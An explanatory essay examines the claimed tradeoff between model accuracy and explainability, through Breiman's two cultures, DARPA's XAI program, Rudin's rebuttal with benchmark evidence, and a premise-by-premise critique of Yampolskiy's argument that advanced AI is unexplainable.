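# The accuracy–explainability tradeoff and the argument that advanced AI cannot be explained

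## What the tradeoff claims: Breiman's argument and DARPA's chart

The accuracy–explainability tradeoff is the claim, widespread in statistics and machine learning, that making a predictive model easier to understand makes its predictions worse. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the claim its best-known form in 2001. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a program based on it in 2016, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since called it a myth. If the claim is true, a hospital or court that insists on a model its staff can check will get more wrong predictions. Otherwise, hospitals and courts may be using models their staff can't check without gaining any accuracy.

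People often also use the term "accuracy–explainability tradeoff" for a separate claim, that more exact explanations of an existing model are harder to follow. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

### One loan decision, two tradeoffs

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past borrowers and wants to predict whether a new applicant will repay. It trains a model on 8,000 of the records and holds back the other 2,000. If the model gets 1,700 of those right, its accuracy is 85%. Accuracy is how often a model's predictions are right on data it did not train on.

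The bank could use a short list of rules: refuse anyone who missed two payments last year or whose debts exceed half their income, and lend to everyone else. This is an interpretable model, whose form lets a person follow how it reaches a prediction. Or the bank could use a black box, of which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds, a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. A neural network with thousands of weights is the first kind, and a four-line formula that a credit bureau refuses to publish is the second.

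A bank that uses a black box may still want to tell applicants why it refused them. A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that someone produces separately, after training. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that says the black box rates people who are behind on their current credit as more likely to default on a new loan. Fidelity is how closely such an account matches what the model computes. If the rule "refuse anyone behind on current credit" agrees with the black box on 1,800 of the 2,000 held-back borrowers, the bank would be giving a false reason for one applicant in ten. This agreement rate can overstate fidelity, since a rule can match a model's answers while using quite different inputs. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that predicts badly.

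The accuracy–explainability tradeoff is about which model the bank should use. If the rule list scores 82% and the black box 85%, the bank will make 60 more mistakes in every 2,000 decisions by choosing the model it can follow. A test on held-back data can show whether such a gap exists for a given task.

The fidelity–comprehensibility tradeoff comes up once the bank has settled on the black box. A printout of every weight would be exact, and the applicant could do nothing with it. A one-sentence reason would be readable and would leave most of the computation out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote this tension down as a formula. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. To explain a refusal, it generates thousands of altered copies of the application, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple model g to the results, giving most weight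 to the copies closest to the original. It looks for the g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the applicant x, L is how badly g mimics f in that neighborhood, and Ω is how complicated g is (for instance, how many inputs it uses). Giving g more inputs can lower L, but it raises Ω. Whether the applicant would in fact have repaid appears nowhere in the formula.

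The two tradeoffs don't always occur together. If a rule list matches the black box's accuracy, the bank loses nothing by choosing it, but any short explanation of the black box still leaves something out. The credit bureau's formula is a black box because it is secret, but it is only four lines long, so an exact explanation would be easy to read.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims that advanced AIs would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the AIs could give. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". "Accurate" describes the explanation here, so it means fidelity.

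### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman criticized how most statisticians worked, and explainability was only part of his argument. He divided statisticians into two cultures. In the data modeling culture, which he estimated included 98% of them, the analyst assumes a form for the process that generated the data. A bank's analyst might assume that default risk is a weighted sum of income, debts and missed payments, plus random noise. The analyst then estimates the weights and interprets them as facts about borrowers. In the algorithmic culture, the analyst treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on new data.

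If a model's assumed form is wrong, its weights describe the model rather than the borrowers. Breiman complained that statisticians checked their assumed forms with tests too weak to catch a bad one. When he simulated a seven-variable problem with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

Thirteen years of consulting had shaped this view. In one project, Breiman tried to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels from more than 450 weather variables with large linear regressions, but the false alarm rate was too high for the forecasts to be usable. In another, he used a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to detect chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. The tree was easy to read as well as accurate, and he had no objection to simple models as such.

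Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. The name comes from the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories of one incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 for a linear regression, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and no variable appears in all three. For the bank, a refusal might depend on debts and income in one equation and on age and time in the job in another, even though the two are about equally accurate. Breiman found the same effect in other kinds of model. When he dropped a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error, and 100 runs of a small neural network ended in 32 distinct solutions of about equal error.

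This weakens a common reason for preferring simple models. A person can follow any of those five-variable equations, but doing so shows only how that equation works, and another equation with the same error implies a different explanation of what drives default. Researchers now call all the near-best models within a chosen class the Rashomon set, and Rudin draws a more hopeful lesson from it. Breiman's remedy was to combine many competing models into one predictor instead of choosing among them.

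### The Occam dilemma

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst grows 50 or 100 trees, each on a randomly altered version of the same records, and lets each tree consider only a few randomly chosen variables at each question, so that the trees differ. To judge a new applicant, the bank runs the application through every tree and counts the results. If 61 of 100 trees predict default and 39 predict repayment, the forest predicts default.

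Breiman gave single decision trees a B on prediction and an A+ on interpretability. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. One branch singled out District N, and as he left he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave random forests an A+ on prediction but an F on interpretability, because tracing how 100 trees arrived at a majority is hopeless. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

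His main evidence was a comparison of forests with single trees on ten data sets. Four of them show the range.

| Data set | Classes to tell apart | Single tree, test error | Forest, test error | Share of the tree's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 26 | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Digits | 10 | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Glass | 6 | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 2 | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

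The forest was more accurate than the single tree on all ten datasets, and by a wide margin on images and letters. But the gap nearly disappears on diabetes, the one of these four that looks most like a loan decision, with a yes-or-no outcome and eight variables. Presumably much of that outcome depends on things nobody recorded, which statisticians call noise, and using a hundred trees instead of one doesn't supply the missing information.

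The table does not show that no interpretable model would have matched the forest. Its single trees all came from CART, an algorithm that Breiman and three colleagues had published in 1984. A better tree-growing method or a rule list might have closed some of the gap. Breiman had somewhat broader support from an earlier project that had compared 18 classifiers, including linear methods. The forest ranked first against them on all four data sets he could use. But Brad Efron, one of four statisticians whose comments the journal printed with the paper, warned that it is easy to cheat in such contests without meaning to, by putting more work into the exciting new method than into the dull old one. The interpretability grades are also just Breiman's opinion. The Colorado judges were not asked to follow the tree that sorts 26 letters, which needs at least 26 endpoints.

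Breiman advised analysts to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and added that from a goal-oriented viewpoint they do not have to choose between the two. He argued that the goal is reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes. A readable model can provide this information, but so can a random forest. The analyst shuffles one variable's values among cases the trees did not train on, so that the variable no longer carries information, and measures how much the error rises.

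Breiman tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables. Logistic regression, the readable method doctors were used to, mispredicted survival 17.4% of the time, and the forest 12.3%. By shuffling, he identified variables 12 and 17, which the logistic regression had not picked out. When he reran logistic regression on variable 12 alone, its error fell to 15.7%.

Breiman offered this as proof that a black box can yield better information than a data model, and it is a good example. It also fits poorly with the Occam dilemma, since a one-variable model, which is about as simple as a model can be, beat a more complicated one. The result is weak evidence either way, because 1.7 points is fewer than three patients in 155 and he picked the variable after looking at the same data.

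Another commentator, D. R. Cox, pointed out a weakness in the advice to put accuracy first. People often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, and he argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. A bank faces this problem in a recession if all its records come from good years. Breiman agreed that simple data models have a place in such cases.

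### A reply from credit scoring

Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac replied that the firm had been avoiding the dilemma for decades. In his simplified example, the task was to use a cardholder's monthly bills and payments over the last 12 months to predict whether the person would stay out of serious arrears for the next six. The engineers turned these 24 numbers into quantities a person would recognize, such as how often the customer had recently been more than two months behind. They used a small tree to split customers into about ten segments and gave each segment its own scorecard, a table of points to add up. They also forced the score to fall as certain measures of delinquency rose. Clients insisted on being able to read the result, and sometimes lawyers and regulators had to approve it. Hoadley called these segmented scorecards "very accurate and very interpretable".

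Hoadley's most striking result came from a different model. While looking for something better than segmented scorecards, he built one large scorecard for everybody, with 162 weights, and nicknamed it the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had already trained on the same data. But Hoadley did not claim that the Fat Scorecard was interpretable, and he gave no error rates for the segmented scorecards that he did call interpretable, so his case does not quite show that an interpretable model can match the network. The Fat Scorecard is arguably fairly readable anyway. It covers 27 characteristics, and each applicant falls into one band of each, so a refusal can be explained by adding 27 numbers, which is tedious but possible. The network's refusals can't be worked through that way. The Fat Scorecard also beat the firm's thinner, traditional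 scorecard on test samples taken up to three years later. A typical scorecard used about 15 characteristics, so there was still some tradeoff between accuracy and explainability among scorecards.

Breiman answered that the Fair, Isaac method was an exception. He offered no count of cases, only a story about a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks. When asked how he explained the networks to clients, the manager said his group fitted trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he added. Breiman concluded that interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed". The clients saw a post hoc explanation, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone checked its fidelity.

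### DARPA's chart

Fifteen years later the tradeoff became a premise of government research. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, stated that there "is an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It said that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, and that the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The next day the program's manager, David Gunning, showed applicants a chart of this tension in a presentation also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). It plotted prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at one end, decision trees at the other, and other methods scattered between them. The slide is labeled "notional". Rudin later objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Gunning and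 Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) used softer wording, saying that there "seems to be" such a tension.

DARPA wanted methods that would be easier to explain at the same level of performance, so it did not treat the curve as a law. It proposed three strategies. The first, deep explanation, meant altering neural networks to learn features a person can recognize, or training a second network to put reasons into words. The second, interpretable models, meant using techniques that learn more structured models from the start, like the bank's rule list. The third, model induction, meant experimenting on any model from the outside to infer an approximate, readable one. DARPA's example of this was LIME.

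These strategies carry different risks. A bank that replaces its black box with a rule list may lose accuracy. If it uses model induction instead, the black box still makes the decisions, so accuracy doesn't change, but the explanation may not faithfully describe the black box. A chart with accuracy on one axis cannot show that loss of fidelity.

According to XAITK, the site for the program's software toolkit, the research ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. Gunning and Aha describe a plan in which users would do a task with a system that gave explanations, with the same system without them, with partial explanations, and with a state-of-the-art system that gave none. Evaluators would then measure how satisfied the users were, how well they could predict the system, how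 well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. The plan also covered the models' accuracy so that, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) puts it, evaluators could detect an explainable system that was less capable than its non-explainable counterpart. Making that comparison across many methods could have provided measurements for the chart.

In a July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the agency's Matt Turek still showed the chart, labelled "notional". The one accuracy comparison he reported went in the opposite direction to the chart's curve. A team at Berkeley used an explanation technique, which finds the parts of an image that a classifier relies on, to check the classifier's first guess against the evidence it had relied on in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.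 This shows that work on explanation need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't test whether an interpretable model could do as well, because the network is no easier to follow afterwards.

Turek reported mostly on users, about 12,700 of whom had taken part in studies. They preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, helped more when the AI was wrong, and could get in the way when they took too much effort to read. Later reviews are less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which user studies often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), the methods have mostly helped developers debug their models, although DARPA had meant them for end users.

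Research at Oregon State University, home of one of the eleven teams, clearly illustrates the tradeoff between fidelity and comprehensibility. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Participants got no explanation, a map of where the AI was attending, bars showing the rewards it expected, or both the map and the bars. Only those who got both described the AI's reasoning significantly better than those who got no explanation, and in every group, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to the next. The researchers then built a different agent, for a game based on StarCraft II, that chooses each move by searching a tree of possible futures. The full tree is a complete and correct explanation of the move because it is the computation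 that produced it, but it was far too big for a person to take in. After several rounds of design, the team settled on a display that shows users only some of the branches.

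## Rudin's rebuttal and the evidence from prediction tasks

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. She doesn't deny that a black box is sometimes more accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a bank's columns for income, debts and missed payments. She argues that on such data, complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones once the analyst has prepared the data properly. She writes that she has worked on many high-stakes applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has not yet come across one that needs a black box.

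One of those projects tried to predict electrical failures in New York City, including manhole fires and explosions, from typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team find mistakes in the data. Fixing those mistakes improved the predictions significantly, so interpretability raised accuracy in this case.

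Rudin objects to DARPA's chart partly because a comparison on a fixed dataset misses this benefit, and partly because the chart has no data or units. She also questions whether it would be fair to compare CART, the 1984 algorithm behind Breiman's single trees, with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

Rudin also argues that keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards doesn't solve the problem. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If an explanation matched the bank's black box on every possible applicant, it would be the same model in readable form, and the bank could use it instead. So if the bank still needs the black box, any readable explanation of the whole model must get some cases wrong.

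Under this argument, a partial statement about a model can still be exactly true. Rudin herself points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge could use that fact without a readable copy of the model.

COMPAS also shows how a stand-in model can mislead. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the journalists' model could have reproduced the scores using a variable that COMPAS never uses.

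### Three rules against 130 factors

COMPAS takes more than 130 factors to compute. Rudin compares it with a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
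3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two priors meets the second rule, so the model predicts arrest. A 40-year-old with two priors meets none of the first three rules, so the model predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates. The list is also harder to miscalculate. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

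CORELS picks the list f that minimizes

(training cases that f gets wrong ÷ n) + λ × (number of rules in f)

where n is the number of training cases and λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 training cases, each rule costs as much as 100 errors. Suppose a three-rule list makes 3,300 errors, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A fourth rule that removes 80 errors would raise the total to 0.362, so CORELS would leave it out. If the rule removed 150 errors, the total would fall to 0.355 and CORELS would add it.

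The formula itself contains a tradeoff, since a higher λ makes the list shorter but less accurate on the training data. Rudin's claim still holds if the rules that CORELS leaves out would have added little accuracy on new data.

Finding the best list is hard because there are far too many possible lists to check one by one. Older methods add conditions greedily, one at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of the possible lists without checking them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. That list is guaranteed to be the best only on the training objective, so it still needs testing on new cases.

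The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against the tradeoff than it looks, because COMPAS is a black box only in the sense that its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could follow it if it were published. The comparison shows that courts gain no accuracy from a secret 130-factor score, but leaves open whether three rules would match a complex machine learning model. On that question, Rudin cites earlier studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

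### A credit contest and a bird classifier

A 2018 contest came closer to testing the tradeoff directly. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which scores each input and adds up the scores. It won the FICO Recognition Prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest's data.

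Images are a harder case, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that adds a "prototype layer" to an ordinary image classifier. During training, the layer picks out parts of the pictures that are typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. To classify a new bird, the network measures how closely parts of its picture resemble these prototypes, then adds up the weighted similarities to determine the answer. The prototypes are therefore part of the computation, unlike a post hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from.

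But the network also learns its own measure of similarity. A person can see that it matched one throat to another, but not whether the match was based on color, texture or lighting. Rudin similarly objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not what it does with that part. The prototype network explains more than a heatmap does, but most of it remains as hard to follow as before.

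### Why a simple and accurate model might exist

Rudin's general argument starts from Breiman's Rashomon effect and runs roughly as follows:

1. A finite dataset can't single out one best model, so many different models predict about equally well. Together they form the Rashomon set.
2. If this set is large and varied, some of its members are probably close to simpler functions.
3. Those simpler functions then predict about as well, so they belong to the set too.
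4. The set therefore often contains a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

The first step is well supported. Breiman found many models with nearly equal accuracy, and researchers can now list every good sparse decision tree for some datasets. Models can look nearly equal because measured accuracy is imprecise. With 2,000 held-back borrowers, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 85% by about 0.8 points, so the bank can't reliably rank models that are closer together than that.

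The argument could fail at its second step, because a large set of accurate models needn't contain a simple one. An analyst who trains a random forest a thousand times with different random choices, for example, gets a thousand models of about equal accuracy, none of which a person can follow. The mathematical version of the argument depends on the further assumption that each good complex model is close to one from a simpler class. This is plausible when a straighter curve can approximate a smooth one, but much less so for telling 26 letters apart. Rudin writes that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models, but this is not a proof.

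Even if all four steps hold, "about equally well" allows some loss of accuracy. If the Rashomon set includes every model within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy, the bank could choose one that makes 20 more mistakes in every 2,000 decisions than the best model would.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as interpretable. Rudin holds that the word cannot have a single definition and that each field must set its own. This is reasonable, since a doctor and a bird-watcher need different things from a model. But the claim that some interpretable model will perform as well is hard to refute if the standard can change after the results are known. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the type and size of model before the comparison.

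### Noise

Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a large Rashomon set is likely when the problem is noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one later falls ill. In such a problem, a complex model that fits the training records closely does worse on new records. The analyst sees this in testing and moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share perform about equally well. Since simple functions can often approximate complex ones, even simpler models may also do well.

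However, it isn't clear that noise forces analysts to use simpler models. A random forest reduces the effect of noise by averaging many trees, and it is still complicated. A more defensible claim is that noise limits how much any model can outperform the others.

Rudin concedes that "unimaginably complex" neural networks now dominate object recognition and language. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so recognizing objects is not a noisy problem, and she puts language in the same category. Her claim that there is no tradeoff is therefore about noisy problems. She thinks Breiman went wrong by treating "simple" as meaning linear models and CART trees. She calls a model simple if it fits on a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and carefully optimized trees. In her view, Hoadley's experience in credit scoring, which Breiman dismissed as an exception, is the norm.

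Breiman's table only partly fits this. Forests beat single trees easily on letters and digits, where the right answer is hardly in doubt, and only slightly on diabetes. But on glass, the forest was clearly better than the tree and still got 22% of cases wrong. If noise had caused those errors, the tree should have been nearly as accurate. They may have another cause, such as too few examples, in which case a high error rate is a poor measure of noise. CART, the algorithm that built the single trees, may also have missed a better tree.

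In a newer comparison, *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested two simple models and several black boxes on seven datasets. One black box, XGBoost, builds a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The scores below are macro F1, which gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
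| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the three tasks about people and money, the better of the simple models comes within 0.03 of XGBoost. Rudin usually works on these kinds of problems, and the results support her. On the gesture task, as on the glass task, the black box is far from perfect and the simple models are much worse.

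Elhadri and her co-authors built a neural network that scores 0.634 on gestures, almost the same as XGBoost. They label its internal features with short rules and call it fully interpretable. But following one decision means reading 32 rules on average for gestures and 115 for forest cover, and the rules describe the features only in part. Whether the gestures data show a tradeoff depends on whether this model counts as interpretable, and by Rudin's sheet-of-paper standard it probably doesn't.

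### Larger comparisons

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the decision the model is used for.

Most recent studies focus on generalized additive models, which fit a curve for each input and add the curves' values to make a prediction. In a model of reoffending, risk can fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't represent. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off"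 on tabular data. This means the tradeoff isn't universal, but there may still be a gap in accuracy on many individual datasets.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It shows how much the choice of interpretable model matters, but it can't measure the tradeoff because it included no black box. On the 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) came first and linear models did poorly. An EBM is an additive model that can also include interactions between some pairs of inputs. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, EBMs had only a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

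Rudin says there is a world of difference between a CART tree and an optimized one. Billa and colleagues found that optimized trees were much smaller than ordinary greedy ones, and so easier to read, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train.

The other finding is that noise seemed to hurt nearly all methods about equally in the regression datasets. If noise helps simple models catch up, linear models should gain on EBMs where the data are noisier. The finding is only weak evidence against Rudin, because the study's measure of noise also rises when data are sparse or the true relationship is jagged.

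### Boosted trees and pretrained models

TabArena, a public benchmark that researchers keep updating, does include black boxes. It has 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression, and ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1000. In *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced it, tuned EBMs already outscored tuned random forests, 1292 to 1201. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a much longer leaderboard from the end of October 2026. All the models below except TabPFN-3.5 are tuned, and each combines several versions of itself.

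| Model | Type | Overall | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained network | 1859 | 1845 | 2144 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1411 | 1416 | 1515 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1359 | 1365 | 1444 |
| EBM | additive | 1254 | 1302 | 1150 |
| Random forest | many trees | 1173 | 1185 | 1183 |
| Linear | weighted sum | 988 | 1070 | 435 |

Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction, but an additive model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), now beats them on classification. This is good evidence for Rudin's view that Breiman underrated simple models. The EBM still trails boosted trees, however. By the standard Elo formula, LightGBM would beat it on about 71% of datasets. The gap is widest in regression, but its size there is very uncertain because it is based on only 13 datasets.

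TabPFN-3.5 would beat the EBM on about 97% of datasets. It belongs to a new kind of model that developers train in advance on a huge number of other tables, usually artificial ones. A bank would give it the records of past borrowers along with the new applicant's, and it would return a prediction without further training. The model is a large neural network, with no formula or tree for the bank to inspect. Models of this kind hold the top places on the leaderboard. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that in November a new version of one called LimiX-2 was leading 109 entries.

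Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, so a model that always wins slightly gets a very high rating. TabArena also reports how much, on average, switching to the best method on each dataset would reduce a given method's error. The reduction is 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5. Very roughly, LightGBM's error is therefore 4% lower than the EBM's, and TabPFN-3.5's is 14% lower. If mistakes fell in the same proportion, a bank whose EBM misclassified 360 of 2,000 applicants would misclassify about 345 with LightGBM and 310 with TabPFN-3.5.

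Rudin's claim that algorithms perform similarly on structured data was about right for boosted trees, but pretrained models have since gained a larger lead over interpretable ones. That affects two rules she proposed for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. If "equally" means no measurable difference, this rule would now seldom apply. The weaker would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A court or a bank would then know how many extra errors to expect if it chose a model its staff can check.

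## Yampolskiy's arguments, premise by premise

Yampolskiy's thesis is about whether people can understand an AI's decisions, not how often its predictions are right, so it could still be true even if interpretable models matched black boxes on every dataset tested so far. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that certain decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He calls the two complementary, but they are nearly equivalent, because if nobody can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.

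The thesis covers only "certain decisions", so a single unexplainable decision by one system would make it true. It also requires explanations to be "100% accurate", so an explanation that is wrong in one case in a billion doesn't count against it. Yampolskiy grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully explainable. His main target is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, operating in new and unrestricted domains.

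Yampolskiy starts by quoting Breiman's remark that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He complains that nobody has taken the tradeoff "to its logical conclusion", then claims that the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it is. But Breiman's error rates measure the accuracy of predictions, not explanations, so they don't support that claim.

Yampolskiy also drops the word "certain" at the end, writing that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. His paper contains a counterexample, a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has few legal replies, a good player can follow the whole line, and the explanation is exact.

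Yampolskiy calls his claims impossibility results. In a later paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he writes that he is seeking impossibility in the mathematical sense, rather than the everyday sense of not seeing how to do something. He also put "Unexplainable" first in the title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. So it's fair to ask whether his arguments are proofs.

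### Simplify or copy

The first argument is about a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant:

1. All hundred inputs contribute to the decision.
2. An explanation either reports every input and weight or leaves some out.
3. A full report is just a copy of the network, which a person can't make use of.
4. An explanation that names the two most important inputs is inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed too and could have changed the result.
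5. So no explanation of the decision is both accurate and comprehensible.

The fourth step fails for some applicants. Suppose the network in effect adds up points and approves anyone who ends at zero or above. An applicant loses 5 points for missed payments and 3 for debts, and the other 98 inputs together can add at most 6. The total can't rise above −2, so the two named inputs guarantee a refusal whatever the other 98 are. Real networks do more than add up points, and proving that two inputs guarantee a decision may take a lot of computing, but nothing rules it out in principle.

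The bank can also answer a narrower question. It might tell the applicant, "You would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two." Staff can test this by changing that one entry and running the network again. If the network now approves the loan, the statement is exactly true, and it's probably what the applicant most wanted to know. Yampolskiy could object that it leaves out nearly everything about how the network works, since he wants an explanation to retain all the information relevant to the decision. But then "accurate" means "complete", and the fourth step is true by definition. His argument would then be close to Rudin's point that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself.

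The second step also omits the possibility that a large network has a short, exact explanation. A network with a million weights might have learned to add two numbers. If it makes no mistakes, "it adds them" describes every output correctly without listing any weights or ignoring any inputs. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how long an exact explanation must be.

Yampolskiy's best reply is that a superintelligence in an unrestricted domain will do something much less tidy than addition. He notes that most people can't explain how they recognize a face, and there may be no short rule to find. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he treated the problem as a matter of degree. If the AI and its listener are nearly equal and the explanation skips only the last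 variable, he said, "maybe it's not that important", but as the gap between them grows, more of the decision goes unexplained. This is easier to believe than the 2019 claim, but it is a prediction about what future AIs will compute, and the mortgage example can't prove it.

### Compression

Yampolskiy's second argument treats explanation as lossless compression, like zipping a file. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. He represents each decision, with the data and model behind it, as a whole number, and points out that no method can shorten every number.

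The counting is correct. There are 8 three-bit strings but only 7 shorter ones (the empty string, two of one bit and four of two bits), so at least one three-bit string has no shorter code of its own. In general, there are 2^N strings of N bits and 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Only 2^(N−9) − 1 strings have N − 10 bits or fewer, so any method can shorten fewer than 1 in 512 of the N-bit strings by 10 bits or more.

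But this argument covers all possible strings, nearly all of which look random, and training doesn't pick networks at random from that set. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself without human games. Someone with the rules of chess, the training code and a record of the random choices made during training could in principle regenerate its millions of weights exactly. If a short program generated those choices, then the rules, the code and that program are together far shorter than the network.

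Yampolskiy has a good reply, which is that this recipe doesn't explain why AlphaZero gave up a bishop on move 20. A network can be highly compressible and still unexplained, but this undermines his own argument because it means that compressibility is the wrong test. Once the bank's rule list has been written as briefly as possible, nobody can compress it further, yet anyone can follow it. Incompressibility is a problem only when the shortest description is too long for a person to follow, and the counting doesn't show that this is true of any particular AI. Yampolskiy even quotes earlier researchers who warned that this kind of complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

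Yampolskiy also considers having the AI make only decisions it can explain, but he rejects this because those wouldn't be the best decisions. His objection uses the accuracy–explainability tradeoff as a premise, and the accuracy lost varies a lot from one task to another.

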